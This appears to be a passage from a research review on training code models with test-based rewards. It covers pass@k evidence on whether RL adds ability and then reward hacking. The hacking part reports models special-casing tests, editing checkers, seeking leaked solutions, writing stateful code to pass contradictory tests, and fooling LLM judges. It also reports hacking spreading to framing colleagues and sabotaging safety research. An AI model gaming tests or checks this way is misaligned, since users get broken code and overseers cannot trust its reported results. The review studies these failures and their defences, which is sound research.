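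The role of longer written reasoning is less clear. Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026), in *Aletheia*, trained models to pick the one correct program from a list of two to five without running any of them. Writing out reasoning before choosing helped the smallest models little but was essential for the 14-billion-parameter ones. Learning from wrong choices as well as right ones helped models of every size. These results suggest reasoning can be valuable when a model judges code, but they don't show that rewards from tests make a model reason for longer when it writes code. Longer reasoning also isn't necessary for a large gain. Jing and colleagues switched off Qwen3-32B's written reasoning during both training and testing, and its share of correct programs still rose from 11.1% to 54.6%.

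## Whether training on tests adds ability or selects what was there

Jing and colleagues' training made Qwen3-32B almost five times as likely to write a correct program. The model may have learned to write programs it could not write before, or it may already have written them occasionally and training made them more common. To find out which, researchers draw many samples from the model as it was just before reinforcement learning and check whether any are correct.

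### One attempt and hundreds of attempts

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. In mathematics, programming and questions about images, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training mostly makes a model better at finding answers it could already produce.

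Yue and colleagues tested two programming models. CodeR1-Zero began as an instruction-trained Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, then had 832 steps of reinforcement learning on about 12,000 problems. According to *Code-R1*, the project that trained it, the starting model solved 24.0% of LiveCodeBench problems with one attempt at each. Yue and colleagues used 279 LiveCodeBench problems from August 2024 to January 2025 and two sets of shorter exercises, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. DeepCoder-14B began as a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Sampling from it took a lot of compute, so they tested it only on LiveCodeBench. Across the whole study, the largest k was typically 128, 256 or 1,024.

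Both starting models had already been trained beyond their base models, so the coding results concern only what reinforcement learning added to that training.

Two invented problems show how a model can improve at k = 1 and get worse at k = 256. Suppose the starting model solves problem A with probability 0.20 and problem B with probability 0.02, and training changes these to 0.90 and 0. The table gives the average pass@k over the two problems.

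| Samples per problem (k) | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 32 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.997 | 0.50 |

With 256 samples, the starting model almost always solves A, and it solves B with probability 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 0.994. The trained model solves A almost every time but never solves B.

Training could make the model stop solving problem B. Only 15% of groups of eight attempts at B would contain both passes and failures, which a group needs to provide a training signal, compared with 83% for problem A. Training on A and similar problems may also favour an approach that doesn't work on B.

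For one stretch of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, Yue and colleagues list which ones each version of the 7B model solved at least once. The starting model solved 23, including four that the trained model missed, and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model missed. A split of four to one could easily be luck, since five tosses of a fair coin come out at least that uneven 37.5% of the time.

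The mathematics results come from more problems. After 450 training steps, Qwen2.5-7B's score on 821 new problems rose from 10.2% to 28.3% with one attempt, but fell from 69.1% to 63.9% with 256 attempts. A model can reach the right number by a wrong argument, and more attempts give it more chances to do so. But when the researchers read the successful answers to some of the hardest problems, they found at least one sound argument for most of those problems. Lucky guesses matter less in programming because a guess will hardly ever pass a full set of unit tests, though a wrong program can still pass weak ones.

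Reinforcement learning also makes a model's samples more alike, which might explain why the trained model solves fewer problems at large k. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the starting model's. This helped slightly, but the starting model still did better. In a later talk, they reported the same pattern in what they called a preliminary experiment on Magistral Medium, a much stronger model.

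Training on another model's answers had a different effect. A Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning stayed well ahead of its base model as k grew. R1's reasoning contains steps that the smaller model would rarely have written on its own, whereas reinforcement learning can reward only what the model itself writes.

### A few decisive tokens

Yue and colleagues also measured how likely the starting model was to write the trained model's answers. They used perplexity, which is 2ᴴ when the cross-entropy, or average surprise per token, is H bits. Under the starting model, the trained model's answers had low perplexity, about as low as that of the answers the starting model was most likely to write. The researchers take this to mean that the trained model's methods were already present in the starting model.

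The test covered only two problems, and an average over a whole answer can hide an unlikely token. One token with a probability of 0.001 would raise the perplexity of a thousand-token answer by only about 0.7%. But the starting model would choose that token about once in a thousand tries, and the rest of the answer might depend on it.

There is some evidence that a small number of token choices account for much of the improvement from training. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a base model answer mathematics problems, but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' most probable tokens differed. Substituting about 4% of the tokens recovered 90.5% of the improvement in pass@1.

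The 4% is the more informative figure, because this procedure would reproduce the trained model's answer exactly if both models always took their most probable token. It suggests that the base model could already write most of the text. But the substituted tokens came from the trained model, and the result doesn't show that the base model would have produced them on its own in a practical number of attempts.

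### A puzzle language the starting model could not use

The strongest evidence against the view that training only selects existing abilities comes from problems that the starting model never solved. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called DELTA to look for such cases. One part uses a programming language they invented for the puzzles in Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game. In these puzzles, each robot carries a strip of coloured tape, and the program decides which robots to accept.

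The following program accepts tapes that contain a red followed by a blue:

```
START start:
    NEXT look
PULLER_RB look:
    [R] red
    [B] look
PULLER_RB red:
    [R] red
    [B] end
END end
```

A puller removes the first colour on the tape and sends the robot to a different place depending on that colour. If no line matches, the program rejects the robot. The language has no variables, so a program has to use the robot's position to keep track of what was removed. When the robot is at `red`, the last colour removed was red. On the tape BRRB, the robot starts at `look` and goes to `look`, `red`, `red` and `end`.

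If a model mistakenly writes `[R] look` in the second puller, the program still accepts RB but rejects RRB, because the second red makes it lose track of the first. The program would pass many tests and fail others, so a reward based on the share of tests passed would give it some credit.

Sun and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 742 puzzles that asked for tapes containing a particular sequence of colours, and tested it on 100 others. Before training, the model failed all 100 test puzzles, with 128 attempts at each. Its average success rate was therefore probably below 0.03%, given at least 12,800 failures and no successes.

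Training with a pass-or-fail reward produced no improvement because every program in every group failed. Rewarding the share of tests passed helped at first, but progress levelled off after about 100 steps, with less than 0.01% of programs passing every test. The researchers then combined the two, starting with the share of tests passed and later switching to pass-or-fail. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of programs passed. The success rate then rose abruptly, and the finished model solved all 100 test puzzles.

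The researchers describe the jump as the moment the model discovered the key strategy. They call it grokking, a term from earlier work on networks that memorise their training examples and only much later start to generalise. But a gradual process could look much the same. Each training step used 768 programs, so even a success rate of 0.1% would produce at least one success in most steps. If each success makes the next more likely, the rate might double at regular intervals. Going from 0.01% to 1% would then take as long as going from 1% to 100%, but the first half would look flat on a chart.

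A supporter of the selection view could reply that the model already knew the general technique. Programs like this one, called finite-state machines, are a standard topic in computer science, and the prompt explained the new syntax. The model may have learned to combine the technique and the syntax reliably. But a few hundred samples from the starting model would almost never have included a working program, so the trained model had gained ability by the measure Yue and colleagues use.

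The two results are compatible. Each step of reinforcement learning selects among programs that the current model writes, but it also changes the model. After several hundred steps, the model may write programs that the starting version practically never would. This can only happen if some failed programs get a higher reward than others early on. In Yue's experiments, rewards were pass-or-fail, so all failed programs got the same reward.

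### Longer training and better-ordered problems

Longer training alone doesn't explain the difference. Yue's mathematics model also trained for 450 steps, and its pass@256 kept falling. Sun and colleagues cite ProRL, a 2025 study of prolonged reinforcement learning that reported new abilities on grid puzzles made of letters, which its starting model did poorly on. They object that ProRL and similar studies trained on large mixtures of tasks, which makes it hard to tell what caused the gain. Mixtures can also hide a gain, because a few problems that the starting model never solves hardly affect the average.

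The problems a model trains on first also matter. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, or planned sequence of training problems, can take a model beyond its base. Sun and colleagues tried two curricula in place of partial credit. Both began with basic puzzles, and their second stages were about equally difficult. The model went on to master the target puzzles when the second stage was about matching patterns of colours, but it made little progress when that stage was about reading the colours as digits of a number. Learning seems to have depended on the model having related skills to build on, much as the mixture account would predict.

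Neither approach works everywhere. On a harder set of Manufactoria puzzles called PREPEND, partial credit slightly raised the share of tests passed, but no program passed every test.

### Which skills carried over to new problems

A model that has learned a real procedure should be able to use it on problems that differ from those it trained on. Sun and colleagues tested this with programs that simulate balls bouncing inside polygons and must report exactly where a ball is at a given time. They trained the same Qwen model on 6,000 basic problems of six kinds, such as a rotating container or added gravity. The starting model could already solve some of them, so they used a pass-or-fail reward from the start. After about 200 steps, success on the training problems jumped to around 70%.

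| Test problems | Correct after training |
|---|---|
| New basic problems | 70–85% |
| Easy variants | 50–75% |
| Medium variants | 15–50% |
| Hard variants | Under 10% |
| New combinations of two trained skills | 60–70% |
| Unusual motion, such as a ball that repeats its path exactly | Near zero |

The combinations are the most interesting result because the starting model had solved almost none of them. Training had covered moving containers and gravity separately, but the trained model could write a simulator that combined them. Sun and colleagues suggest that combining skills is easier in code than in mathematics because a programmer can often join two working pieces without inventing a new method.

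The failures on unusual motion show the limits of what the model learned. The researchers say these cases require a different kind of solution, and training on ordinary bouncing didn't supply one. By the five levels this report uses to sort evidence, the model had become good at combining known parts, but there is little sign that it could work out new ones.

### Eight attempts at repairing real projects

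The dispute extends to coding agents. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder model to fix bugs in real software, using 230 issues from SWE-bench Verified for training and keeping 270 for testing. They first trained the model on 5,061 weighted examples of its own earlier work, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct fixes and tests that catch incorrect fixes.

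With eight attempts per issue, the starting model produced at least one correct repair for 126 of the test issues (46.7%). This rose to 138 (51.1%) after the first stage and 164 (60.7%) after reinforcement learning. The gain from reinforcement learning was about the same on projects excluded from the training.

The reward for tests gave extra credit to the tokens of each assertion that caught a wrong repair. To find out whether it mattered which assertions got the credit, the researchers ran a control that shuffled this credit among the assertions while keeping the total the same. All the versions with reinforcement learning in this table started from the model in the second row.

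| Training | pass@1 (%) | pass@8 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9 | 46.7 |
| Examples only | 35.2 | 51.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for correct repairs only | 39.6 | 56.7 |
| Same, plus a reward for each test as a whole | 40.7 | 58.5 |
| Same, plus credit for individual assertions | 43.0 | 60.7 |
| Same, with the credit shuffled | 40.0 | 57.8 |

With shuffled credit, pass@8 was still 6.7 points higher than before reinforcement learning, which is about 70% of the full gain. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on crediting the right assertions. The difference in pass@8 between proper and shuffled credit was only eight issues, which could be chance. The shuffled version still received an accurate reward for correct repairs, so this was not a test of random rewards. Shuffling hurt the model's tests much more than pass@8. Repairs that passed these tests were correct 41.7%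 of the time with proper credit and 31.5% with shuffled credit.

A higher pass@8 doesn't show whether the model gained new abilities, because eight attempts may be too few for the starting model to catch up. In the example with problems A and B, the trained model was still slightly ahead at k = 8 but far behind at k = 32. A much better test would be to draw several hundred attempts from the starting model on the issues that only the trained model solved, though this would take a lot of compute because each attempt can take dozens of steps.

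Another result in the study suggests that the model could already make many of the repairs before training. The researchers gave the untrained model eight different sets of instructions for approaching a repair, and at least one of the eight worked on 305 of the 500 issues, or 61.0%. This is close to the trained model's 60.7%, although the two results come from different sets of issues and different budgets. Varying the instructions may have produced repairs that repeated sampling with one prompt rarely did.

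On DeepSWE, a harder set of 113 tasks, neither the starting model nor the trained one completed any task in eight attempts. Some of the gains on the easier issues may not reflect better programming skill, since the share of attempts with a formatting error or too much text for the model to read fell from 20.3% to 10.4% after the first stage of training.

### Rewards that ignored the answer

If training mainly brings out existing habits, even a meaningless reward might help. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found that it sometimes does. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with GRPO, giving each answer a reward of 1 or 0 at random, with equal probability. The model's score on MATH-500, a public set of 500 problems, rose by 21.4 points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding only answers that matched a particular wrong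 answer raised it by 24.1.

The random rewards seem to have brought out a habit that the researchers call code reasoning. The model often wrote Python in its answers and then wrote what the code would print, though it could not run programs. Asked for the distance between two points, for example, it wrote a short program and correctly gave the output as 10.816653826391969. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, and these were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without code. After training with random rewards, the share with code reached 95.6%.

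Answering with code more often could have a large effect on the score. If answers with code had stayed right 60.9% of the time and answers without it 28.0%, the increase in code would have raised the overall score to about 59.5%. That rise is roughly half of the actual gain. The rest must have come from something else, and the researchers mention less repetition as one possibility.

They also raised the model's score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training, by making it begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python". The same sentence lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B, a model with no such habit, from 36.8% to 15.2%. Random rewards generally didn't help Llama or OLMo2, a model from another family, and sometimes made them worse.

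Coin tosses favour no answer over another, so the random pushes should cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues argue that they don't, because GRPO limits how much a single update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 reaches it at 0.012, but a token with a probability of 0.90 can never reach it, because that would require a probability of 1.08. The limit therefore holds back rare choices more than common ones, and training drifts towards what the model already tends to do. When they removed the limit, scores no longer rose consistently, though some runs went up or down by chance.

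Other researchers doubt this explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) suggests that the model had seen the test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, reports that the Qwen model could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, while Llama 3.1 8B could complete 3.8%. On a clean set of problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Shao and colleagues' own results were similar on a 2025 contest held after the models' training data ended. Rewards for anything other than correct answers changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

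Contamination may not fully explain the effect either. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that researchers have found contamination only in test sets, and that its own training problems are not among the listed sources of the Qwen model's data. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), Llama benefited from random or otherwise faulty rewards on two kinds of logic puzzle while almost never writing code. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two versions of OLMo-2 on the same answers with the same random rewards and got different results, so the effect must depend partly on the model being trained.

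*Checking the Checkers* calls the question open. These experiments all concern mathematics and logic puzzles, so they don't show that random test results would make a model better at programming. But they mean that a higher score after training is poor evidence that the reward taught the model anything, unless the researchers also tried a meaningless reward and a test newer than the model.

With correct rewards, but not with random ones, the Qwen model's use of code rose at first and then declined, while its answers in ordinary language became more accurate. Shao and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was learning from the rewards as well as changing how often it used code.

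### When a rare success becomes a reliable one

Whether the trained models have new abilities depends partly on how often a model must succeed before we say it can do something. A language model gives almost every text at least a tiny probability, so with enough samples it would write almost any program. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and limit k, the number of samples, to what is practical today. That is reasonable, but it makes the boundary of a model's abilities depend on the price of computing.

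Whether training appears to add ability also depends on the size of the task. Suppose a project needs 20 functions, and training raises the model's probability of getting each one right from 0.20 to 0.90. With 256 samples per function, both the starting and trained models would solve all 20, so pass@256 would show no gain. But if each attempt must produce the whole project, the starting model succeeds about once in 10¹⁴ attempts and the trained model about 12% of the time, so the same training appears to add an entirely new ability.

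Good tests for each function would remove most of this advantage, as in the earlier calculation with 200 decisions, because the starting model would then need only about 100 attempts in all. Without such tests, a model that is usually right the first time is far more useful.

None of this shows how the model reaches its answers, since pass@k only counts correct programs. A model might track program state properly in 2% of its samples and match patterns in the rest. Reinforcement learning could make it track state most of the time. The method would have been there from the start, as the selection view holds, but the model would have gone from usually matching patterns to usually reasoning. One way to look for this change would be to give a model Yang and colleagues' altered programs before and after reinforcement learning. If training had made tracking more common, the model should give the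 familiar program's output less often afterward.

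## When training on tests teaches passing instead of solving

Reinforcement learning from tests makes a model more likely to write programs that pass, whether or not they solve the problem. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns the reward without doing the task the reward was meant to measure. In programming, a common form is special-casing, where a program checks for the tested inputs and returns their expected outputs.

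Suppose a problem asks for the number of days in February of a given year, and its only tests are that 2023 gives 28 and 2024 gives 29. Here are three attempts:

```
def february_a(year):
    return 29 if year == 2024 else 28

def february_b(year):
    return 29 if year % 4 == 0 else 28

def february_c(year):
    if year % 100 == 0:
        return 29 if year % 400 == 0 else 28
    return 29 if year % 4 == 0 else 28
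```

All three programs pass the tests. The first is special-cased and gets every leap year outside the tests wrong. The second follows a real rule but misses its exception for years like 1900, when February had 28 days. Only the third is correct. The reward depends only on the test results, so all three earn the same reward, and training makes each of them more probable.

### How wrong programs can take over

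Suppose a model solves a harder problem in 1% of its samples and special-cases the tests in another 2%. Out of 800 samples, 8 solve the problem and 16 pass the tests without solving it. All 24 get a reward of 1, so two thirds of the programs that training reinforces are wrong. If training increases both kinds by the same factor until 90% of samples pass, only 30% will solve the problem.

The real result could be worse, because training reinforces what the model samples. The more common kind of program gets more updates and may crowd out the other. Special-casing is more likely to crowd out real solutions on hard problems, because it requires only looking at the tests, however difficult the real solution is.

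Some training runs do teach a model to pass tests without solving the problem. *hacktrace* (2026) lists 20 runs, ten with a parameter called λ set to 0 and ten with it set to 10. With λ at 0, seven runs ended in reward hacking, passing the visible tests at least 90% of the time but all the tests only 1.7% of the time. With λ at 10, two runs ended in reward hacking. Seven others passed the visible tests less often than the seven hacking runs at λ = 0 (42% to 55% of the time) but passed all the tests more often (23% to 45% of the time).

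### A small number of bad examples

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce a hack that the model sometimes writes. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) found that earlier training can accidentally introduce such a hack. The model had to combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. It received the puzzle in one file and the checker in another, and it could change both. It earned the reward if the checker passed. The researchers also checked whether the answer solved the original puzzle, but did not use this in training.

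Only two of eight models learned to hack when trained directly with reinforcement learning. The researchers then tried training models first on 15,599 worked answers from OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept only answers that passed the checker, a common way to clean such data, but about 1.2% of these had passed through tampering. Qwen2.5-7B had not learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone, but when it was trained on these answers first, it hacked 96.3% of the time at temperature 0. Fewer than 200 bad examples were enough, and the filter could not remove them because it kept any answer that passed the checker.

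The examples also seem to have taught a particular way to hack. Qwen2.5-7B almost always changed the checker, as some of o4-mini's answers had, while a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that learned to hack without the examples always changed the puzzle. Llama 3.1 8B received the same training as Qwen2.5-7B, including the examples, but hardly ever hacked.

Khalifa and colleagues then tested the models on HumanEval, showing them up to three tests per problem and hiding the rest. Among Qwen2.5-7B's programs that passed the visible tests, the share that special-cased them rose from 3% before this training to 38% after it. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, it rose from 4% to 41%. Special-casing a checker's inputs is different from changing the checker, so the models had learned something broader than one technique. The exact figures are less certain because another language model classified the programs, and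 its agreement with human judges was only moderate to substantial.

How far hacking spreads also depends on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that a tendency to hack spreads from one coding problem to another much more readily in OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models than in the Qwen 3 family. The team also found it harder than expected to produce any reward hacking through reinforcement learning.

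### Tests that no honest program can pass

It is hard to measure reward hacking by counting wrong programs that pass, because many are ordinary mistakes. A model might write `february_b` simply because it overlooked 1900. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by changing tests so that they contradict the task description. One version changes a single expected value, as if a test required February 2023 to have 29 days. The other adds a test that contradicts an existing one, so that the same input must produce two different results.

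The researchers told the models to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. Any program that passed had therefore violated the instructions. They tested the models on 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 hard contest problems from LiveCodeBench, and allowed repeated submissions with feedback.

With one value changed in the tests, GPT-5 passed 76% of the software tasks but only 2.9% of the contest problems. The table shows the percentage of tasks with contradictory tests that each of three models passed under different instructions.

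| Tasks | Model | Looser instructions | Strict instructions | Strict, with a formal way to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest problems | GPT-5 | 92 | 1 | Not reported |
| Contest problems | o3 | Over 85 | 33 | Not reported |
| Software projects | GPT-5 | 66 | 54 | 9 |
| Software projects | o3 | Not reported | 49 | 12 |
| Software projects | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55 | 50 | Much smaller drop |

The prompt's wording greatly affected the results on the contest problems. The loosest prompt told the model to follow the description and also to pass all the tests. The model could not do both, so a pass is better evidence of which instruction it favoured than of disregard for the user. Conflicting instructions could not explain a pass under the strict prompt, yet GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 still passed about half of the software tasks.

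These rates come from tasks that can't be passed honestly, so they aren't estimates for ordinary work. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents hard contest problems along with most of the tests, which the agents could read and edit. On 145 problems with sound tests, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5 special-cased the tests 0.7% of the time, Claude Code with Sonnet 4 did so 2.1% of the time, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro never did. On nine problems where the tests were faulty or rejected some correct answers, Codex special-cased four, Claude Code three and Gemini CLI two.

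Nine problems are too few for precise rates, but the results are consistent with ImpossibleBench in showing that models special-case much more often when honest attempts fail. This matters for training because a wrong test does more damage than a weak one. A weak test rewards both correct and incorrect programs, while a test that contradicts the task rewards only programs that violate the task.

Claude Code also wrote what Gabor and colleagues call heuristic solutions on 20.7% of the problems with sound tests. These programs work for many of the tested inputs but don't solve the problem in general. For example, a program might solve small cases and return a fixed answer for large ones. A programmer might reasonably submit such a program if they said it was a best effort. The researchers consider these solutions undesirable but don't count them as reward hacking.

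### Whether looking for the answer takes planning

A model can also earn the reward by finding an existing solution. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an automated audit by the coding-tool company Cursor, in which one Claude model had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful runs on a public benchmark.

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested whether models would look for the answers to problems they had not seen before. Each model worked in an environment from which the answers could not leak, but nearly every model looked for them anyway. The attempts clustered on the hardest problems and became more specialised as they went on. Models differed in how often they tried and how far they went.

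Gui argues that this is a shortcut learned in training environments that leaked their answers, not a sign of intelligence. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports the first half of that process. In early training runs, models earned rewards by reusing solutions left in the environment, and the developers had to remove the leaks. The Countdown-Code results show that a model may need little exposure to learn such a shortcut. A learned habit would also explain why models search even when there is nothing to find. But the models' behaviour after training is not enough to establish how they acquired it.

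Some evidence suggests that reward hacking can also require planning. In Gui's tests, the models searched mostly when a problem was hard and went on to other methods, so their behaviour seems to have depended on how the work was going. In a clearer case from *ImpossibleBench*, some models faced with two contradictory tests wrote programs that recorded earlier calls and gave a different answer the second time, so that both tests would pass. To write such a program, a model has to work out the order in which the tests will run and what the program will have stored by the time each one runs. This is the kind of state tracking that the meaning account predicts.

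Models also don't hack simply because they misunderstand the request. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models showed awareness that users didn't want this behaviour and disavowed it when asked. That doesn't prove that a model considers the user's wishes while hacking, because it could answer a direct question correctly without using that knowledge during the task.

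Gui and Zhong's group also found opposite effects of difficulty. In ImpossibleBench, models passed more of the altered tasks when the original versions were easier. The results probably differ because models could solve Gui's easier problems honestly, so they had no need to search for a way around the tests. ImpossibleBench's tasks had no honest solution, and a model that understood a project well could probably get around its tests more easily.

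Gui's claim is mostly about where the behaviour comes from, while the planning argument is about what it requires. Training could explain why a model starts to search, and the search could still require reasoning. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model in environments with leaks and another in sealed environments, then putting both in a new environment with a different kind of leak. If only the first copy searched, that would support Gui's explanation. If it also adapted its search to the new leak, a memorised routine would not fully explain its behaviour.

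### When the behaviour spreads beyond code

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models that learned to reward hack in its coding environments also began to misbehave elsewhere. According to the summary of that study in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety research. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to many other kinds.

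Inoculation prompting was the most reliable remedy Anthropic tested. The training prompts tell the model that reward hacking is acceptable in that setting. The model still learns to hack, but the behaviour does not spread to other settings. This may be because rewarding a hack also reinforces a general disregard for what people want only when the hack is forbidden.

Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on 103 contest problems with deliberately wrong tests and included hints in the prompt about how to get around them. They then tested it in situations unrelated to contest problems. In one, the model was a trading assistant that could expand its role by framing a human colleague for breaking financial rules. Models that had learned to hack scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a combined measure of misalignment. Models trained with an inoculation prompt also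 hacked, but their misalignment scores were very similar to those of models that never learned to hack. Fixing the flaws in the training environment also worked.

They then tried to deliver the same message before reinforcement learning, by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The model then described reward hacking favourably when questioned and defended this view in debate. But after it learned to hack, its misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than without the documents. What a model says about a behaviour can therefore be a poor guide to how training on that behaviour will change the model.

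Learning to hack tests does not always lead to other misaligned behaviour. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, repeated Anthropic's experiment with four open models. When the prompt described the hacks and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to hack in most runs, but the effect on other behaviour was inconsistent. When the models instead learned about the hacks from documents, one version of Olmo 7B framed a colleague in 65% of tests, and another, trained the same way with a different random seed, did so in 39%. In a third setup, training made GPT-OSS 120B less misaligned overall.

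Golechha and colleagues also saw no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting, according to Jose and Stastny. The results may disagree partly because the models and their earlier training differed. In most of these experiments, the researchers also told the models about the hacks beforehand, which developers don't normally do. The results are good evidence that reward hacking in code can affect a model's other behavior, but they aren't enough to predict how large the effect will be in a particular model.

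### Hidden tests and better tests

Two more tests, one for 2028 and one for 1900, would distinguish the February programs. The special-cased program fails only the 2028 test, and the program with the incomplete rule fails only the 1900 test. Both tests are needed, and somebody has to write them and check that they are correct.

Stronger tests also reduce how often the model gets a training signal. Suppose hidden tests catch 90% of the special-cased programs in the earlier example. The model still solves the problem in 1% of its samples, but only 0.2% now pass without solving it, so five sixths of the reinforced programs are correct. However, a group of eight samples provides a training signal only if it contains a passing program, and the share of groups with one falls from about 22% to 9%. The developer may need to draw more samples or start with easier problems.

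When Zhong and colleagues hid the altered tests from models, the pass rate on those tests fell almost to zero. But the models also did worse on the original tasks, where the tests had shown what the project expected. Letting the models read the tests but not change them restored most of the lost performance. Read-only access worked well against cheating by Claude Opus 4.1, which had mainly edited tests, but it could not stop special-casing.

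Feedback involves a similar trade-off. Averaged across the models, allowing repeated submissions raised success on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised the pass rate on tasks with contradictory tests from 33% to 38%.

### Checking the code itself

Testing a program's output can't reveal that the program used a forbidden method to get the right answer. For example, a model might be asked to write a fast matrix multiplication kernel in Triton, a language for writing kernels, the small programs that do calculations on graphics processors. The model can instead call the multiplication routine in PyTorch, an existing library, and add a kernel that does nothing useful, and the output will still be right for every input.

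*TritonRL* (Woo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore rewarded a program only if it also passed two checks on its text. Fixed rules checked that the program contained a real kernel and did not call PyTorch to do the kernel's work, and a 235-billion-parameter language model judged whether the kernel did what the task required. The table gives pass@10 in percent for three 8-billion-parameter models, first by output alone and then with the checks added.

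| Model | Single operations, output only | With checks | Combined operations, output only | With checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, before Triton training | 25 | 23 | 56 | 0 |
| AutoTriton | 87 | 57 | 94 | 1 |
| TritonRL | 81 | 78 | 77 | 23 |

AutoTriton was also trained with reinforcement learning from tests, but without the same checks. It seems better than TritonRL on both kinds of task until the checks are added. It then loses 30 points on single operations and nearly all of its score on combined ones. TritonRL loses only three points on single operations, but most of its apparent success on combined operations disappears, so it still used the shortcut on the harder tasks. This may be partly because its reinforcement learning used only single-operation tasks.

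The two models also had different training data, so the checks may not account for the whole difference between them. Woo and colleagues scored TritonRL with the same kind of checks they used to train it, so if it had learned to write kernels that fool the judge, the table would not show it. Running a large judge on every sampled program also adds considerably to the cost of training a small model.

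Language models can judge short programs well by reading the code. In *EvilGenie*, GPT-5 caught every known case of reward hacking on the problems with sound tests and raised one false alarm, though the researchers had only 12 examples in all. Hidden tests were less reliable, because three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed all of them and a few legitimate programs failed on an edge case. On *ImpossibleBench*, Claude models caught 86% to 89% of violations on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on software projects. In one case, the judge accepted a model's claim that it had broken the specification to preserve "backward compatibility".

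### Penalties, cleaner data and clearer instructions

Khalifa and colleagues compared several remedies on the Qwen2.5-7B model that had seen o4-mini's bad examples. All of them kept hacking below 20%, but they differed widely in how well the model could still solve the puzzles honestly. A strict instruction during training not to touch the tests reduced the share it solved to zero. A milder version also lowered the share, which settled near 40%. Inoculation prompting lowered it early in training, and the model only partly recovered.

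Removing the bad examples before training worked best. Hacking stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles. Filtering this way requires a reliable way to check every example, though the developer only has to run the check once. Reliable checking is easy for arithmetic puzzles and much harder for large software projects, where tests are often the only check available.

Reducing the reward for detected hacks also let the model keep improving at the puzzles, and it lowered special-casing on HumanEval from 38% to 15%. This method requires running a detector on every sample throughout training. In this experiment, a simple file comparison was enough because every hack changed a file. The same detector would miss `february_a`, which doesn't change the tests.

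The size of the penalty may matter less than it seems. In the version with the largest penalty, a hack still earned 0.25, while an honest failure earned 0. Suppose one of eight programs hacks the checker and the other seven fail. Under the standard GRPO formula, the hack's advantage is 2.65, the same as with a reward of 1, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the reduction. The penalty has an effect only when the same group contains an honest solution. On problems the model never solves, it would still learn to hack unless hacking earned no more than failing.

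Clearer instructions are the easiest remedy once a model is in use. They cut GPT-5's cheating rate on the contest problems from 92% to 1%. On software projects, giving GPT-5 a formal way to stop and ask for help worked much better than strict wording alone. Zhong and colleagues found that this option reduced performance on ordinary tasks relatively little, but a person has to look at the problem each time a model stops.

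## What coding evaluations can and cannot establish

Hidden tests and checks on the code make it harder for a model to pass without solving the problem. But even when a model passes without cheating, the result shows only that its program behaved correctly on the tested inputs. The better the tests, the more likely the program is to work on other inputs, but passing them doesn't show how the model came to write it.

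### How many tests are enough

Suppose a program is wrong on 5% of its possible inputs, and each test uses an input drawn at random. The program passes all n tests with probability 0.95ⁿ, which is about 60% for 10 tests and 8% for 50. If the program is wrong on only one input in a thousand, it takes about 3,000 random tests to have a 95% chance of finding the mistake.

Weak tests also inflate a model's score. In an invented example, 60% of a model's programs are correct and the rest are each wrong on 5% of inputs. With 10 tests per problem, the model scores about 84%, and more than a quarter of its passing programs are wrong. With 50 tests, it scores 63%.

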